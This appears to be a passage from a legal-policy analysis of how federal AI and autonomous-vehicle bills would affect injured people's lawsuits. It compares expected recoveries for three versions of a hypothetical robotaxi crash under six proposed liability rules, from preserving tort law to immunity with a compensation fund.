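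Senate negotiators are working on a separate bill that would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, let the government block unsafe releases and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a Reuters report. No bill text had been published by mid-September. For an injured person, the most important detail is who could enforce the duty. If only the government could, the bill might replace state law with a duty that victims cannot sue to enforce.

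Other proposals would expand liability. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under federal law for defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict liability. Companies that deploy AI could ask a court to dismiss them from a suit if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft provides that it does not preempt any "body of common law", according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier to sue developers.

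| Law or proposal | Effect on an injured person's claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio cybersecurity law | Complete defense to data-breach tort claims for a company that proves it kept a recognised program | Law since 2018 |
| California SB 813 | Audit is relevant but not conclusive | Law since September 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No claim for critical harms unless intentional or reckless | In committee in April 2026 |
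| RISE Act | No claim against qualifying developers for errors when licensed professionals use the AI | In Senate committee |
| Great American AI Act | Common-law remedies preserved | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed auditors almost fully immune | In House committee |
| AI LEAD Act | New federal claims against developers | Not enacted |

### Six rules applied to the Pellam crash

Pellam's robotaxi injured someone in each of three versions of the case. In Version A, its software missed a pedestrian. In Version B, it had no airbag for a front-seat passenger. In Version C, it hit a pedestrian while driving in rain, which NHTSA had forbidden. The injured person could collect at most $8 million in each version. Under current law, uncertainty over preemption reduced the value of every claim.

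Each rule below would specify its effect on lawsuits, which removes the uncertainty about that effect. The chances of winning at trial stay at 50, 40 and 70 percent unless the rule changes them. The estimates are also based on the assumptions that a presumption in the company's favor halves the passenger's chance of winning the airbag claim, the cap is $5 million per person, an insurer that must pay first does so in 90 percent of cases, and the compensation fund pays every victim a fixed $1 million. All figures are expected recoveries without punitive damages.

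| Rule | A: missed pedestrian | B: no airbag | C: forbidden rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | $3.6 million | $1.6 million | $5.32 million |
| Tort law left whole | $4.0 million | $3.2 million | $5.6 million |
| Rebuttable presumption for equipment | $4.0 million | $1.6 million | $5.6 million |
| No punitive damages | $4.0 million | $3.2 million | $5.6 million |
| $5 million cap with insurance | $2.5 million | $2.0 million | $3.5 million |
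| Insurer pays first | $7.2 million | $7.2 million | $7.2 million |
| Immunity with a fund | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |

The rules also affect which safety improvements Pellam has a financial reason to make. Suppose better night-time detection would cost $30 million a year and prevent ten Version A crashes. Under full tort liability, those crashes cost Pellam $40 million on average, so the improvement pays for itself. With the cap, they cost Pellam $25 million, so a company that considered only liability would not make the improvement. Pellam is responsible for $80 million of the victims' losses under either rule.

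**Leave tort law whole.** A drafter could write:

> An exemption under this section does not, expressly or by implication, preempt or limit any State-law claim for death, injury or property damage, and no court shall infer a federal purpose that would do so.

The last part of this rule is there because of *Geier*. The rule fails when the regulator is right and the jury is wrong. If NHTSA accepted Pellam's padded panel because an airbag could hurt passengers who lean forward, a few verdicts for unbelted passengers might push the company to install the more dangerous equipment. The clause would also remove whatever protection *Geier* now gives a company against repeated verdicts over a missing brake pedal.

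**A rebuttable presumption.** This version confines the protection to what the agency examined:

> A court shall presume that a feature is not defective if the agency exempted it from a standard after finding it at least as safe as the standard requires. The plaintiff may rebut the presumption with any evidence, including evidence the agency did not consider. The presumption does not apply to driving software, or to an exemption holder whose breach of a condition of the exemption contributed to the injury.

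On the assumed figures, the passenger's claim would be worth the same under the presumption as it is now. Under current law, that value reflects an even chance that the claim is preempted, while the presumption would let the passenger try to prove that NHTSA tested only belted dummies. The clause requires a finding about the particular feature, which NHTSA can now skip if it finds the car as safe overall, so the agency would have to write more detailed decisions.

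The danger is that courts may treat a rebuttable presumption as conclusive. Texas's presumption is also called rebuttable, but the dissent in *Milburn* thought the majority had made it conclusive. A broader presumption would be worse. If it covered the whole exempt vehicle and halved the pedestrian's odds of winning in Version A too, the claim would fall to $2 million, although NHTSA never found that the software drives safely. Pellam's ten crashes would then cost it $20 million, which is less than the cost of the fix.

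**No punitive damages.** Connecticut has such a rule for businesses with a recognised cybersecurity program, and Texas adopted one for small businesses in 2025. For an exemption, it might read:

> A court may not award punitive damages for harm caused by an exempt product unless the holder knowingly breached a condition of the exemption.

Victims keep their full compensation, and companies no longer have to fear an award like the $200 million in *Benavides*. The exception matters in the rain case. Suppose a jury that finds for the pedestrian has a 30 percent chance of adding $10 million in punitive damages. That adds $2.1 million to Pellam's expected liability, which Pellam should not escape if it ignored the limit on which NHTSA based its permission.

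The clause fails when the company knew of a danger that no condition covered, such as software that misjudges bicycles at dusk. A drafter could add an exception for conscious disregard of a known danger, but that is close to the test courts already use, so the rule would change very little.

**A cap with compulsory insurance.** The federal law on anti-terrorism technology takes this approach, limiting a seller's liability to the insurance it must carry. California already requires companies testing self-driving cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. The cap could match:

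> A holder's liability for injury to any one person shall not exceed $5,000,000, adjusted each year for inflation, if the holder kept insurance that would pay that amount to every person injured.

The cap seems harsh compared with full tort liability only if we assume that Pellam can pay. If Pellam were a start-up with only $2 million and no insurance, the pedestrian's 50 percent chance of recovering damages in Version A would be worth $1 million, compared with $2.5 million under the cap with insurance.

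A cap reduces compensation only for the people with the worst injuries, since it doesn't affect a $200,000 claim. The clause also treats a company that broke the rain condition the same as one that had an ordinary software failure. The inflation adjustment matters too, because a fixed cap loses value over time. California capped pain-and-suffering damages in malpractice cases at $250,000 in 1975 and did not raise the cap until a 2022 law, when it would have taken about $1.3 million to match the original value.

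**The insurer pays first.** The United Kingdom chose this rule in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road in Great Britain, its insurer must compensate anyone injured. The victim does not have to find a defect or a careless engineer. The insurer can reduce the payment for the victim's own fault, and can then recover its money from whoever is responsible, such as the manufacturer. An American version might read:

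> When an exempt vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer shall pay each injured person's losses, less that person's share of fault, and may recover the payment from any person legally responsible.

The British scheme is attractive because it gives the same result in all three versions of the crash. The passenger in Version B no longer has to argue about an airbag, because it is enough that the car swerved into a truck and she was hurt. The scheme has little track record, since Britain has had few self-driving cars.

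In the United States, it would most likely fail by providing too little insurance. British drivers must carry unlimited cover for personal injury. In Texas the insurer's duty would end at $30,000 unless the clause set a higher limit. With a $5 million limit, the pedestrian's expected payment would be $4.5 million, and recovering the rest would require an ordinary lawsuit. The word "causes" will also lead to disputes, because someone who steps in front of a car that brakes perfectly has been hit by an automated vehicle but perhaps not injured because of it. And if insurers find it too expensive to sue manufacturers and charge every fleet the same premium, careless companies will pay no more than careful ones.

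**Immunity with a compensation fund.** Congress did this for childhood vaccines in 1986. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, injured families must apply to it before they can sue, and in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court held that the law bars design-defect claims altogether. For robotaxis the clause might be:

> No person may sue the holder of an exemption for an injury that the fund covers. The fund shall pay without proof of fault, and the agency shall set each holder's yearly contribution based on that holder's record of injuries.

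The vaccine program has paid out billions of dollars, and it keeps companies making products that save far more people than they hurt. But it still limits payments for death and for pain and suffering to $250,000 each, the amounts Congress set in 1986. The fund for pandemic products has a much worse record, having paid very few of the thousands of claims it has received over Covid-19 products. That fund accompanies a legal immunity, and the FRONTIER Act borrows the immunity's definition of willful misconduct.

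For Pellam, a fixed $1 million is an eighth of what the pedestrian could win in court. Only the contribution formula in the clause gives the company a reason to improve its software. But under that formula the ten crashes would cost it $10 million a year, a third of the price of the fix. A flat tax per mile would cost it the same whether or not it fixed anything. The fund would also end the lawsuits in which victims obtain internal records, so the regulator would have to find the late detections itself.
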